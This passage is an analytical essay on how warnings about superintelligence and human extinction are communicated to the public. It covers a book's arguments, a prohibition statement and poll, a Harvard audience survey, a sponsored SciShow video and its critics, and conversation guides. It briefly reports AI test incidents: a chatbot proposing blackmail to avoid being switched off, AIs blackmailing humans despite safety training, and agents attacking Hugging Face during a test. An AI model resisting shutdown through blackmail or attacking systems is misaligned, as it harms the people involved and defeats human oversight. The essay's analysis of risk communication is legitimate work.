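The authors are right that a warning can be true even if someone profits from it. But few readers can judge for themselves whether a superintelligence would have dangerous goals, so most reasonably look at who is speaking and why. The authors' long record helps them more here than their arguments do. A researcher made the same point to Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca, saying that the worry is decades old but conceding that company heads may sometimes exaggerate. Some listeners remain unconvinced. After Soares appeared in an interview with the science presenter Hank Green, the blogger fromjason complained that nobody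 could tell where his message ended and "big tech’s lobbying begins", and cited MIRI's funding from the investor Peter Thiel and a selfie of Yudkowsky with Altman.

*Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* answers the objection in its title by saying that the world is big enough for several issues. It asks readers to imagine nuclear power plants that earn more the further their owners enrich the uranium, until one ignites the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment. Companies would keep enriching because every step before the last was profitable. The piece argues that AI likewise brings wealth up to a threshold nobody can locate, whereas no investors are putting billions into creating superviruses.

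This explains why the issue is urgent, but it does little to address worries about limited budgets and legislators' time, especially since the authors add that an American child born today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. A government that believed this would give almost everything else lower priority. In September 2025 the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch (2025) said that it took long-term risks seriously but rejected AGI as the sole focus, and objected that the schools of thought behind such warnings receive "outsized resources". Saying that the world has room for many problems doesn't answer the group's complaint about resources.

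### Why the authors refuse to begin with deepfakes

Other campaigners advised people worried about superintelligence to talk about jobs, bioterrorism or data centres' water use. Soares argues against this in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He says that audiences notice when someone argues for an issue they privately consider secondary, and that direct conversation goes better. He adds that measures against deepfakes will not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence.

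His third reason matches what happened with global warming, when people proposed sensible pollution controls that did little about carbon dioxide. The second is a claim about audiences, which he supports with his own experience. Soares describes dinners at which people brought up AI-assisted terrorists and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI wiping out humanity within three years. Officials who accept a dinner with AI researchers are an unusual audience, and Soares has no count of those who stayed silent. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Semafor's technology editor asked about the risk of sounding alarmist, and Yudkowsky accepted that "maybe" some people would be turned off.

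A year later, a blunt warning reached a very large public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had over 110 million views on X, and that people were alarmed to learn that AI researchers calculate the odds of human extinction. This supports Soares insofar as bluntness did not stop the message from spreading. But the view count doesn't measure how people interpreted the post or how many believed it.

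The authors also decline to combine superintelligence with other complaints about AI. Some people had urged them to oppose AI art or robotic weapons as well, so that the message would simply be anti-AI. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the book's website, they answer that they need everyone who opposes human extinction, including people who like AI art. They cite the Cold War, when East and West each treated nuclear war as a separate danger from the other side and set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. This only partly answers Dexsin's worry that the extinction argument would get mixed up with complaints about "art theft", because the authors can't stop listeners from raising those complaints themselves.

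Some people who share their fear disagree with treating superintelligence as a separate subject. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for connecting it to other concerns about AI, and suggests that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may lead people to worry about existential risk because they already feel them.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a short *Statement on Superintelligence* for the public to sign. It asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

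A context paragraph above the statement distinguishes AI tools from superintelligence. It begins with the hope that "innovative AI tools" may bring health and prosperity, then says that "alongside tools", leading companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade. It goes on to list the feared results, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security risks and possible human extinction.

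*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the current version of the press release on the institute's website, contrasts superintelligence with the "controllable AI tools" the signatories want, which would solve specific problems in health, energy and education. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" for that purpose, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore asked for rapid work on tools that cure diseases. Someone who uses AI at work can therefore sign without feeling like a hypocrite, and those who fear extinction can sign alongside those who fear unemployment.

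But the division leaves out ChatGPT, the product that most people know. It isn't a specialised tool for curing a disease, and it can't outperform every human at nearly everything. Soares and Yudkowsky treat it as a stage on the way to superintelligence. The institute doesn't say which category it belongs in, so readers have to decide for themselves.

One prominent signatory appeared to group superintelligence with the AI products people already use. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt welcomed specific tools for curing diseases, then asked whether AI also needs to imitate humans, groom children and "turn us all into slop junkies". He said this is what big technology companies mean when they talk about building superintelligence. He may have meant that the companies' grand talk is a cover for selling advertisements, which would be a version of the hype objection. Or he may have thought superintelligence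 was a more powerful version of what he already disliked. On either reading, the statement he signed called for prohibiting something quite different from what he described, and the institute printed his comment in its own press release. Some other signatories may have understood the statement the same way.

The 2025 statement is less open than the CAIS statement to the suspicion that it serves the AI companies. Several company heads signed the CAIS statement. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a forum post about the 2025 statement, reports that the chief executives of the leading American companies were all invited to sign it and none did. Calling for a prohibition is a poor way to promote a product, and the missing signatures are clearer evidence of this than an argument about motives would be.

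At the same time, the institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they can prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. In the institute's announcement, which Fortune (2025) quoted, its president Max Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who don't choose the fastest option may be undecided or want something in between. The 64% figure is the better measure of support for the statement's demand.

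Participants also read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before they answered. The poll therefore shows that many Americans oppose superhuman AI once they have read an explanation of the term, but not that they would picture anything beyond ChatGPT if they saw the term in a headline.

### How readers bring the subject back to present AI

Both campaigns face the same difficulty. If speakers separate superintelligence completely from present AI, they have only an argument about a machine nobody has seen. If they support the argument with chatbots, they invite listeners to judge it by what chatbots do, including their mistakes, their slop and their usefulness.

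Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, illustrates the first half of the difficulty most clearly. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he argues that people who had spent years thinking about the consequences of rogue AI took the recent excitement as proof that they had been right. He wants them to show that superintelligence is close before they ask everyone else to plan for it, and says there are real problems to deal with in the meantime. Telling him again that the danger is a future system would only confirm his complaint. The evidence he needs can only come from AI that exists now.

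Such evidence may not persuade Newport either. In September 2026 he discussed an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that OpenAI's agents had carried out during a test. He thought the attack was a good picture of the near future, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He understood the warning about extinction but thought the incident pointed to a smaller danger. The disagreement is about evidence, so a clearer definition of superintelligence would not settle it.

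Other listeners bring the conversation back to chatbots unprompted. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes people who respond to talk of superintelligence by naming something that language models can't do. That would be a good reply to the claim that language models are superintelligent, but the speaker hasn't made that claim. Soares and Yudkowsky's "No" is aimed at this misunderstanding.

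In a comment under a review of the book in the magazine The Argument, one reader accepted for the sake of argument that a data centre might one day run the equivalent of a million Einsteins, but doubted that they would have more control over the world than the current American government. The reader then turned to the "lots of harms" that AI can cause now. Another commenter preferred the reviewer's framing for sceptical friends. These are two self-selected readers, but the first shows that someone can understand that the subject is a future machine and still end up talking about present harms.

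Present AI can also make people hopeful. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host told Soares that ChatGPT and Claude seem to be trying to help and mostly succeed, and asked why that shouldn't reassure anyone. Soares answered with the book's analogy between training an AI and human evolution. The question was fair, because if a few delusional conversations are evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, millions of helpful ones look like evidence too. A speaker who cites the delusional conversations has to explain why the helpful ones count for less. The authors try to do this with the example of John, whose ordinary good behaviour does not excuse his worst.

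The book's way of using chatbots as evidence is probably the least likely to mislead, because it concerns whether developers can control what they build. Speakers who only list harms give the audience nothing they can apply to a different system. But the argument about control takes several steps, and a listener who remembers only the story about the mechanic will remember a warning about chatbots.

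### The survey at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience thought before and after hearing the book's case at a public science lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

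About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before-and-after answers of 89 of them to an anonymous survey. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. Participants chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. They also said how confident they were in their answer and whether they agreed with the CAIS statement.

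The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the median can only move by whole ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

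The largest changes came from people who knew least about the subject:

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Estimate rose | Same | Fell | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All participants | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

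The last row includes one person who had heard nothing. The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers did not simply start lower and catch up. They also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But newcomers might also feel surer for worse reasons after an hour with a confident speaker, and the survey can't show which happened.

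Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimate, both downward, which is too few to establish a pattern. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have responded to Kestin's question about whether language models are easier to align with human goals because they learn from human data. If so, they drew reassurance from present AI, as the podcast host did.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening lecture about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and its starting estimates were very unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% on a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. A national poll the same year found 70% agreement with the CAIS statement, compared with 93% at Harvard before Soares spoke.

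The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject, or after Kestin's counterarguments alone. People who had just heard Soares argue that AI may kill everyone could guess which answer he hoped for. They rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and the hour of argument may have changed how much they thought they had known. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and may have been less impressed. Nobody surveyed the participants again weeks later. Soares was the speaker, the book's co-author and one of the study's two authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, the social pressure and the limits of a single event.

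Within those limits, the study gives some reason to think that a long, direct discussion of superintelligence can raise concern among people who came willingly and knew little. The audience probably included more than the already convinced, because 43% of participants began with estimates below 40%, and starting estimates did not significantly predict whether people would change them. But even someone who puts extinction at 10% takes the possibility seriously enough to attend a lecture about it. Dexsin's acquaintances, who stopped listening at any hint of more-than-human intelligence, would not have attended. The survey's questions mentioned only "future AI advances", so the results can't show whether those who came were picturing a superintelligence or a much more powerful ChatGPT.

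## A sponsored video on losing control of AI, made for a science audience

Unlike the Harvard audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on AI and extinction, SciShow's subscribers signed up for a YouTube channel about science in general. ControlAI (2025), a British non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, announced on 31 October that it had partnered on a new video with SciShow, which it said had over 8 million subscribers. In the video, *We've Lost Control of AI*, the presenter Hank Green explained why experts are worried. ControlAI paid for the episode, which had drawn 1.8 million views by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

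### What Green told viewers

The fullest account of the episode comes from a hostile viewer, the blogger at fromjason.xyz, who had also complained about Green's interview with Nate Soares. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) appeared on 3 December, and a draft of it, *Zebras all the way down*, includes more of Green's wording.

Green opened with a warning of catastrophe. He said that a "hunk of computer code" can mimic a person's agency "without us really knowing how", and compared it to a black box. He cited the 2023 CAIS statement, which he described as signed by Nobel Prize winners, scientists and even the heads of AI companies. He ended by recommending ControlAI, and the video's description encouraged viewers to sign up for the group's tools for contacting politicians.

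Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, replied with a video called *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. He disputes several points that Green used as evidence. Green compared AI development with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He also mentioned OpenAI's claim about a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a test of an Anthropic model that involved bioweapons, and quoted an essay by Anthropic's chief executive on how little anyone understands about how AI systems work internally.

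The argument seems to have been that companies are quickly improving AI they do not understand, that scientists and the companies themselves are worried, and that viewers should therefore press their lawmakers to act.

Soares and Yudkowsky warn about a machine that nobody has built. The title of the SciShow video puts the loss of control in the past and refers only to "AI", which to many viewers means chatbots and image generators. ControlAI's announcement mentioned superintelligence, but someone scrolling past the title could reasonably take it for a complaint about fake videos.

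### An audience that already disliked AI

Many of Green's followers had heard him make that complaint. At the end of September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates realistic video from a prompt. Green scrolled through the results, including clips of Martin Luther King Jr. using Gen Z slang, and posted a furious response captioned "Give me a single reason why Sora2 should exist". The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty* reports that he called the product a "lawsuit magnet" and told people who scrolled "SlopTok" for fun to re-examine how they use media.

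He also mocked OpenAI's finances. He said the plan had been for AI to replace 40% of workers at a fraction of the cost, so if the company was going to depend on advertising, "then it's nothing".

The commenters The Daily Dot quoted were relieved to hear this. One felt "vindication", and another complained that AI had taken over the things that bring people joy instead of the jobs nobody wanted. A reporter picked these comments, so we can't infer from them what millions of subscribers think.

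They do suggest why this audience was hard to warn about superintelligence. Viewers who had enjoyed Green's attack on Sora 2 could assimilate the SciShow video, taking it as another criticism of the same kind. Anyone who had accepted his point about OpenAI's finances also had reason to doubt the new warning, since a company that has resorted to selling advertisements beside joke videos doesn't seem close to building a superhuman machine.

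### The hype objection

The loudest critics thought Green was doing the AI companies' advertising for them. Brown said ControlAI had contacted him about working together. He looked into the organisation and felt it acted as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The blogger agreed.

SciShow viewers can't examine a language model themselves, so they have to trust the presenter, and in this case an organisation with a definite conclusion to promote was paying the presenter. This objection holds even if OpenAI made no secret payment. The blogger at fromjason.xyz writes of the episode, "The video itself is the advertisement," and contrasts it with ordinary sponsorship, in which a reviewer chooses to talk about iPads and then stops to sell a screen protector. The screen protector company has little stake in what the reviewer says about the iPad.

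The complaint also covers Green's sources. In a draft, the blogger traces every point in the video to Anthropic, ControlAI or CAIS. Anthropic and the company heads who signed the CAIS statement gain if people believe their models are powerful. A viewer who distrusts these companies has little reason to accept a warning based on their tests and essays.

The companies could also gain from the laws that such a warning encourages. If a government requires a licence to build advanced AI, a large company can afford the lawyers and audits, which people who release models for anyone to download often can't. The blogger believes that ControlAI is lobbying for licences and that these would end open-source AI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, a company head could sincerely fear catastrophe and still profit from licensing.

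The money behind the wider movement adds to the suspicion. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn as the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and both invested early in Anthropic. The blogger found ControlAI's funding "opaque", but neither the blogger nor the newspaper shows that these men fund it.

This kind of suspicion spreads easily. On a forum whose users mock claims about AI, the user corbin praised a second video by Brown but thought Brown was "too busy hunting for whoever is paying" the channels. Corbin then spent a few minutes looking into the backers of another channel the video mentioned.

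### The missing word

The blogger's most damaging claim is that Green read viewers the CAIS statement, which is about "the risk of extinction from AI", without the word "extinction". The video's description also omitted the word, while the linked ControlAI page used it three times. The blogger suggests that Green may have wanted to spare people anxiety or may have felt embarrassed. Or the aim may have been to worry viewers just enough that they would click through without asking too many questions.

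The wording preserved in the draft suggests that Green paraphrased the first half of the sentence as "addressing the risk of AI" and started quoting at "should be a global priority". If so, he didn't cut a word out of a quotation, but his viewers still didn't learn which risk the signatories meant.

Only the word "extinction" made it clear to people who know AI by its slop that the sentence was not about their usual complaint. Without it, a viewer could agree that "the risk of AI" belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war while thinking of deepfakes. Including it would not have prevented every misunderstanding, since Bruce Schneier signed the full statement and still took it to mean something milder.

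The omission doesn't look like ControlAI's general policy. Its social media posts from the same weeks mention extinction openly, as does another video it supported, by the animation channel Rational Animations. According to Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video*, one of the channel's writers wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and the script moves from today's chatbots to AI that poses "a significant extinction risk to humanity". ControlAI's announcement of the SciShow episode doesn't name a scriptwriter.

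### Checking the critics' facts

Several of the critics' factual claims are wrong or doubtful. The blogger writes that the CAIS statement "is not the document signed by multiple Nobel Prize winners". But the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories includes Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, the year after they signed. Green was therefore right to speak of Nobel Prize winners in 2025, although Hassabis was also one of the company heads he mentioned.

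Brown's own source list for his second video, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, names Hinton as a laureate who signed the statement but does not mention Hassabis. In one passage of the blogger's draft, Green speaks of "Nobel Peace Prize winners", which fits neither man. If Green did say "Peace", his critics had some reason to think he had mixed up two documents, which may explain the confusion.

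The other document is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which several Peace Prize laureates signed. Its organisers published it in September 2025, more than two years after the CAIS statement, so it can't be the original, although the blogger, following Brown, refers to it that way and calls it "the actual statement".

In his second video, Brown also accuses SciShow, the animated science channel Kurzgesagt and the presenter Kyle Hill of spreading the idea that nobody can stop or regulate AI. The charge fits the SciShow video poorly, because its sponsor, ControlAI, wants national laws and treaties to stop superintelligence. It would also be strange for an organisation with that aim to produce propaganda for companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

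His complaint about the Manhattan Project is harder to judge. His source list puts the announcement of nuclear fission in January 1939 and the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years later. Researchers have worked on neural networks since the 1940s, so Brown can fairly say that the bomb arrived faster. But a technology can take 80 years to become dangerous, so the comparison is weak evidence about the risk.

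Brown has a better case on the Anthropic test, which he lists as a misleading example, pointing out that the testers had disabled the model's safeguards. Doing this is a useful way to find out what a model could do without them, but it would be misleading to present the result as a model escaping its makers' control.

### A statement that names present and future harms together

Brown and the blogger prefer the Red Lines call because it lists dangers they recognise. The two documents differ in other ways as well:

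| | CAIS statement | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2023 | September 2025 |
| Harms named | Extinction | Engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment, human rights violations |
| Loss of human control | Not mentioned | Increasingly likely "in the coming years" |
| Demand | Make the risk a global priority | An international agreement on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 |
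| Nobel laureates | At least 2 | 12, including 3 honoured through an organisation |
| AI companies | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Senior staff of the same companies |

The organisers' press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), stresses that support had spread from AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. That makes it harder to dismiss the call as an industry project, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and Dan Hendrycks. The blogger accuses Hendrycks's organisation, CAIS, of lobbying for the companies.

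The Red Lines website also proposes that governments create bodies "to license advanced AI systems". If licences are a sign that large companies are trying to shut out competitors, the same objection applies to the document the critics prefer.

The call demands limits on both familiar and future harms. Its website suggests possible limits of each kind, such as a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material and a ban on AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human permission. The statement itself does not mention copied art or slop, so it still leaves out an illustrator's complaint.

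The blogger's reaction shows what this approach can gain and where it can fail. The blogger quotes the list of harms, calls it "a little more like something respectable experts would sign" and approves that it never mentions extinction. But the list opens with a warning that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities", and the blogger doesn't quote the next paragraph, according to which many experts expect humans to find it increasingly difficult to keep control. That is very close to the subject of the SciShow video. The blogger respected the document that named present harms, but seems to have taken from it mainly what they already believed.

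### How ControlAI and Green replied

In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Miotti defended paying creators by pointing to a "massive awareness gap" between the public and experts. He said people now get much of their information from online creators, so a campaign has to reach them there. This explains why ControlAI pays for videos but doesn't address whether viewers should trust them.

Industry money has also gone to the other side. The newspaper describes political campaign groups, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump, that call people in AI safety "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. So AI companies have different interests in these warnings, and some fund groups that use a version of the blogger's argument against a competitor.

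Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, gave the most balanced reply. He told the newspaper that advocates were not raising the alarm to help the AI companies, but that he saw a real risk that many were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Campaigners can hold honest views and still choose demands that the companies find comfortable, though ControlAI's demand for a ban on superintelligence is not a comfortable one for them.

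Green told the newspaper in a statement that he wanted to show viewers a range of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that he took all these views seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He added that he was a very optimistic person and that the technology was "very weird".

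This fits his other work. *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, a third-party summary of one of his own videos, reports that he discussed many worries, from slop and sycophantic chatbots to superintelligence. He was most concerned that a few companies could come to define reality for billions of people.

A presenter may explain a view he doesn't hold, and Green's doubts make it hard to see him as a convert or a paid believer. But viewers who trust Green's judgement would probably want to know that he leans against the view he is being sponsored to present, and the blogger's account of the video mentions no such reservation. His doubts also make the blogger's guess about embarrassment more plausible, since someone who finds talk of extinction a little silly might well avoid the word. Soares had argued that audiences notice when a speaker's real view differs from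 the stated one, and the blogger sensed something was off several months before Green explained his position.

### Trust in the presenter after August 2026

Green's standing with his audience suffered in the summer of 2026 over an issue unrelated to ControlAI. Some viewers suspected that he was reading an AI-generated script in a video because he said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase chatbots often use. In *‘I’m mortified’*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that Green said he had improvised the line himself during a conversation with a guest, but admitted that he had used ChatGPT to research the script.

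He apologised on Reddit for relying too heavily on AI as a research aid and paused the videos on his personal channel. He said he was disturbed by how companies train AI models and by the economic power they have gathered, but was "not a pure AI-hater". He told his viewers they needed to know "that my words are mine".

Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* includes other science communicators' responses to the episode. Joe Hanson, who presents *Be Smart* on the American public broadcaster PBS, said that a trusted relationship with the audience "is our currency". When ControlAI sponsors a popular presenter, it is paying for that trust, which the presenter can lose over something unrelated to the sponsor's message.

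Green's use of ChatGPT may have made his warnings about AI of any kind less convincing to viewers who object to any use of generative AI, though it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. If four ordinary words were enough to start the argument, some of these viewers watch closely for signs of generative AI. Nobody has measured whether people who saw the SciShow video changed their minds about it afterwards.

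Tying a video to one organisation carries a similar risk. In a LessWrong discussion of *RA x ControlAI video*, one commenter thought the Rational Animations film was great but wished it had ended with general advice about what people can do, instead of a call to support ControlAI. The commenter thought this would have been less likely to betray viewers' trust. Another participant conceded that a general ending would have lasted better because it would not depend on one organisation's reputation.

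### Paying and training creators

ControlAI is one of several organisations that now work through creators to reach people outside elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors had previously spent about a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging those institutions to take existential risk seriously.

The Future of Life Institute had worked with SciShow on an earlier episode, *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*. The title corrects a misunderstanding people pick up from films, and according to the episode's description, AI can already influence our lives in many ways without being conscious. The institute has since funded 30 projects through a digital media programme, on which it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

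The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. At least 60% of what they made had to concern AI's effects on society, and either workplace automation or catastrophe counted. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly discusses AI in terms of jobs, and her audience is about 70% women. Her videos may reach people who would never watch a lecture by Soares, but they may also leave those people thinking that jobs are the only issue.

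Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the research group Palisade, recommended a more direct approach at the same event. He had learned to drop technical terms such as "recursive self-improvement", because people outside the field don't understand them, but he tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more. Like Soares's stories about dinners with officials, this is one man's account of conversations with people willing to talk to him.

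Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the fellows how much a title can matter. He had made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmailing someone to stay switched on. At first the video flopped. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and by his account the video then reached 10 million views.

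YouTube may have started recommending the video for other reasons, so the new title may not explain all of its success. "Murder" is harder to mistake for a chatbot error than "blackmail" is. But a viewer drawn in by the word may remember a killer robot and forget that this was an experiment, which would give sceptics a fair reason to call the warning science fiction.

### What the view counts measure

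ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and the first months of 2026. The SciShow episode received more than 200 times as many, so paying an established presenter got the campaign a much larger audience.

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti also reports that between December 2024 and January 2026 the organisation worked with creators on 14 videos, and more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. Miotti does not say how many of these people came from SciShow. Even if all 30,000 had, that would be about one person for every 60 views of the episode.

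Writing to a lawmaker takes more effort than watching a video, so these figures are better evidence of an effect than the view count. Still, a person might send a message because they fear extinction, want OpenAI to stop making fake videos, or like Hank Green. ControlAI says it helps hundreds of thousands of people "understand" the risk of extinction, but its report counts videos, subscribers and messages and includes no test of understanding.

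Such a test would not be difficult. Researchers could show one group the episode as SciShow released it and another a version in which Green reads the whole CAIS sentence, then ask both groups what the experts fear. The answers would show whether viewers needed to hear the word "extinction" to know what the video was about.

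## Conversation guides and short explainers for sceptical listeners

Someone talking to a friend can ask what the friend thinks the danger is, which Hank Green couldn't do with the viewers of his video. Campaigners have written guides for this kind of conversation, and three of the guides give quite different advice on how to respond when the listener says that AI is theft, spam or a fad.

### What the guides advise

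The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises speakers to begin with shared values, such as wanting cars and medicines to work as intended, and to avoid jargon. Its core warning consists of two claims: many experts believe people will soon create AIs far smarter than humans, and there is a good chance that nobody will be able to control them. The guide recommends replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction", a phrase that does not appear in the SciShow video.

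The guide advises speakers to support the warning with real incidents. It lists deepfake frauds that tricked executives, AIs that blackmailed humans despite safety training, and ChatGPT encouraging a teenage user towards suicide. It calls the move from these incidents to more capable future systems "a small step". This is bridging, which campaigners tested on focus groups in 2026. A shorter version, the Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety*, uses milder examples, such as self-driving car crashes.

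Speakers should also listen first, because the other person's worries may lead to the subject of catastrophic risk. The longer guide connects unemployment with people losing control over their lives, bias with AIs that don't learn what people want them to learn, and misinformation with deception by AI. These connections are loose, since a person afraid of losing a job to a cheaper machine isn't thinking about humanity losing power to AI. If the speaker treats the two fears as the same, the listener may well think the conversation is only about jobs.

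Everyday language can cause a similar problem. *AI safety doesn't have to be weird*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a pitch that begins by saying AI is getting more powerful, makes a lot of mistakes and is being used more widely. A commenter who uses a similar pitch admitted that it understates the risk from superintelligence. A listener who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact could agree with the whole pitch and expect only more invented facts.

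ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* also advises starting with the listener's concerns, but relies more on analogies. One is that engineers check bridges and aircraft closely because a failure could kill people, so AI that could do wider damage deserves scrutiny too. Another is that early nuclear scientists thought about containment and cooling before any reactor was running, because nobody can add such features afterwards.

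In its guide, ControlAI advises speakers to acknowledge a sceptic's point and then turn to their own message. In the sample reply, the speaker grants that doubt is understandable, then says that the chief executives and developers of AI systems are themselves worried, and adds quotations. In one, Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10% and 25%. A listener who thinks such warnings are advertising will trust him least, so Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom the guide also quotes, would be better choices for that listener.

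In the third guide, a LessWrong user recommends agreeing rather than arguing with someone who insists that AI will never become superintelligent and that everything it generates is slop. The user reasons that people should stop AI whether it is a hoax or an existential risk, so the speaker and listener are already on the same side.

None of the guides mentions stolen art, so the first row of this table applies their general advice:

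| The listener says | Center for AI Safety | ControlAI | LessWrong guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is theft | Ask about it and look for a link with control over AI | Acknowledge it, then turn to the larger risk | Agree that people should stop AI |
| AI is spam | Treat it as a worry about reliability and deception | Discuss it as a near-term problem that leads to bigger ones | Agree, without defending what AI generates |
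| AI is a fad | Cite experts and real incidents | Describe what AI can already do and quote experts | Agree that people should stop a hoax |

### An invented conversation with an illustrator

The following conversation is invented, and the reactions in it are guesses. An illustrator tells a friend that AI steals art and that people who call it dangerous are making it sound cleverer than it is.

A friend who had read the Center for AI Safety guide would ask the sceptical listener what had happened to her work. The friend might then say, "AI companies can't control what they've already built. One of these chatbots encouraged a teenager towards suicide. A lot of experts think we'll soon have AIs far smarter than us, and we may not be able to control those either."

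She would probably conclude that the companies are even more reckless than she had thought. That is some progress, because carelessness about control is part of the argument about superintelligence. But she still has no reason to believe that anyone can build an AI smarter than people, and she may simply add the teenager's case to her list of harms. She would have learned less from the deepfake fraud, because the software did what the criminals wanted and she already knew that AI makes fake images.

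Following ControlAI's advice, the friend might say, "That's a fair complaint. But engineers have to check that a bridge will hold before anyone can drive over it, while AI companies don't have to prove anything. The head of Anthropic himself says there's a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe."

The illustrator would probably agree that companies should prove their products safe. But she might picture AI killing people the way a bridge does, by breaking down, perhaps in a hospital or a power grid, as in the guide's own version of the analogy. Soares and Yudkowsky are instead afraid of an AI that is very good at achieving its goals. The quotation could also backfire, because in it the head of an AI company tells her how powerful his product may become.

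The friend who had read the LessWrong guide would say, "Then we want the same thing. We should stop it whether it's a con or could kill us all." The sceptical listener would probably be pleased, and might even go to a protest, but her beliefs about the danger would not change.

The friend could add "What frightens me isn't about art, though" to that reply. This would at least tell her that there are two subjects, but Kempton's interview with John about the greenhouse effect suggests that it might not be enough.

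### Where agreement breaks down

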